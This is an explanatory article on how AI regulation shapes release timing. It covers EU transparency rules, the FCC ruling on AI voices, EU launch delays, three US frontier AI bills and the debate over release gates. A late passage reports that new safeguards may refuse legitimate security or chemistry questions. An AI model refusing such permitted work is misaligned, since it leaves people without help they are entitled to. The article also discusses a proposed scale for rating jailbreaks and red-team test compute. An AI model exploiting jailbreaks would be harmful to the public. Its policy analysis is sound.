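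Marking live speech is harder than marking a finished file because the developer has to add the mark as the sound leaves the server, and compression on a phone line may damage it. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission published guidelines on the transparency rules on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rules took effect. A voluntary code on marking had more than 180 signatories by early August.

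The Omnibus added one outright ban. From 2 December, nobody may offer AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

#### The US ruling on robocalls

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent, as they do for recorded messages.

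The Commission could move so quickly because it was interpreting an existing law. The ruling binds whoever places the call, so a developer can release a new voice model without seeking permission. It also does not cover a restaurant's AI assistant that only answers the phone.

### Features that reached Europe late

OpenAI finished rolling out Advanced Voice Mode to paying ChatGPT users in most countries in late September 2024. Subscribers in the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein got it on 22 October. When OpenAI added live video and screen sharing that December, it initially excluded the same countries. Altman had attributed the earlier delay to additional external review required in some jurisdictions, but he didn't name a law.

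Data protection reviews seem a likelier cause of the delay in Europe than the AI Act's restrictions on emotion recognition, which many people blamed. The Act's ban took effect in February 2025, more than three months after Europeans got the feature, and it covers only workplaces and schools. Switzerland isn't subject to the Act. However, no regulator announced that it had held up the launch.

Meta withheld its models for much longer. In July 2024 it said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The licenses for the Llama 3.2 vision models and, in April 2025, the whole Llama 4 family excluded people and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others had built on these models.

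Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection. In June 2024, the Irish regulator had asked it to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. No regulator had banned the multimodal models, though. Meta released text models in the EU and offered the multimodal ones in Britain, where data protection law is nearly the same. OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral all sold models in the EU that could interpret images. European law may have made a release riskier for Meta, but the company chose to withhold the models. That choice also put pressure on lawmakers whose rules Meta wanted to change.

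The evidence is better for Google's chatbot Bard. The Irish regulator said publicly in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it enough information about privacy. Bard reached the EU in July, almost four months after its American launch.

Such gaps are not inevitable. GPT-Live came out worldwide on a single day in July 2026, almost a year after the EU's duties for frontier models took effect. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of a US government order rather than EU rules.

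### Would the bills in Congress delay a release?

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in whether an ordinary release would have to wait:

| Bill | Ordinary release | Model judged too dangerous |
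|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No general wait for approval | In the July version, 45 days under a provisional order and 90 under a final one, renewable |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Waits for approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Waits for government testing, as does use inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block release |

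*Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act before its later revision. Under that version, a provisional order followed directly by a final one could stop a model for 135 days. Officials would then need a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk to renew the order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its action.

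Under the other two bills, the delay depends as much on when a review starts as on how long it lasts. Suppose a review takes 30 days and the company needs 20 more days to prepare its launch. If both start together, the review delays the launch by 10 days. If the review starts only when the company is ready, it delays the launch by 30. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, so reviews could begin before a model was finished. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent organizations to check models, and how early they could start would depend on their access.

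The SAFE AI Act could also slow development itself, because it would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within bounds. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer.

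The bill's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 15 flagship models in that time. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem.

Lighter rules add little or no delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a public report before or at release, so a company can publish it on launch day. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required much the same, including a list of the kinds of output a model can produce.

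### Arguments over release gates

The most obvious objection to making companies wait is that people lose the benefits in the meantime. OpenAI specifically mentioned cyber defenders, who need strong models to find flaws before attackers do. Supporters of a required wait can answer that the US government let some defenders regain access first, since the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June operate and protect critical infrastructure.

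But two weeks is a short head start. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender with a model of this class needs about ten weeks on average to find a flaw and ship a patch. The 13-day preview lasted less than a fifth of that time, and the great majority of defenders were not included. It probably did more to give CAISI time for testing than to get software repaired.

Gates may also favor companies that are already large. OpenAI could keep experts in Washington for weeks, and Anthropic has promised the government dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power. A startup would struggle to do either. But a rule that covers only the most capable models would spare most startups, because training such a model already costs more than they can raise. The effect on customers is a stronger objection, because the 20 or so companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had a better model than their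 competitors for 13 days, and the public did not know who they were.

Critics of the June actions objected more to the lack of rules than to the waiting. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could punish a company they disliked. Just Security noted that some people suspected this had happened to Anthropic, because the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February.

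This is a strong objection to what happened in June, but it is a better argument for a well-written law than for no law. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed much of the criticism with written findings, expiry dates and a hearing. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current practice into a formal licensing system.

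A law would still need a sensible threshold for recalls. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero for what it adds to existing tools. Companies have an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of their own models, so the scale would be more credible if CAISI did the scoring.

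### Does any rule cover speed?

None of these laws, orders and bills appears to limit how fast a model may answer, or to require safety tests at the speed customers will get. Some of them do consider a model's input and output types. The AI Act's criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk include these types, training computation and number of users, but not output speed.

The Code of Practice comes closest to addressing output speed. It calls for evaluators to adjust how much computation a model may use during a test, so that they don't underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. This covers the amount of computation, but not how fast the model produces output. The code also requires a company to update its safety report if something undermines the report's conclusions. A service like Ultrafast might undermine them in some cases, but the company would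 be the first to judge whether it had.

Government pressure can slow products even without a rule on speed. Fable 5 now hands more coding requests to an older model because of the classifier Anthropic trained during the shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra can pause mid-answer while another model checks the response. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* warns that engineers with legitimate questions about security or chemistry may face refusals and longer waits. It also notes that even Luna, which OpenAI sells for its speed, now has safeguards that companies once reserved for their strongest models.
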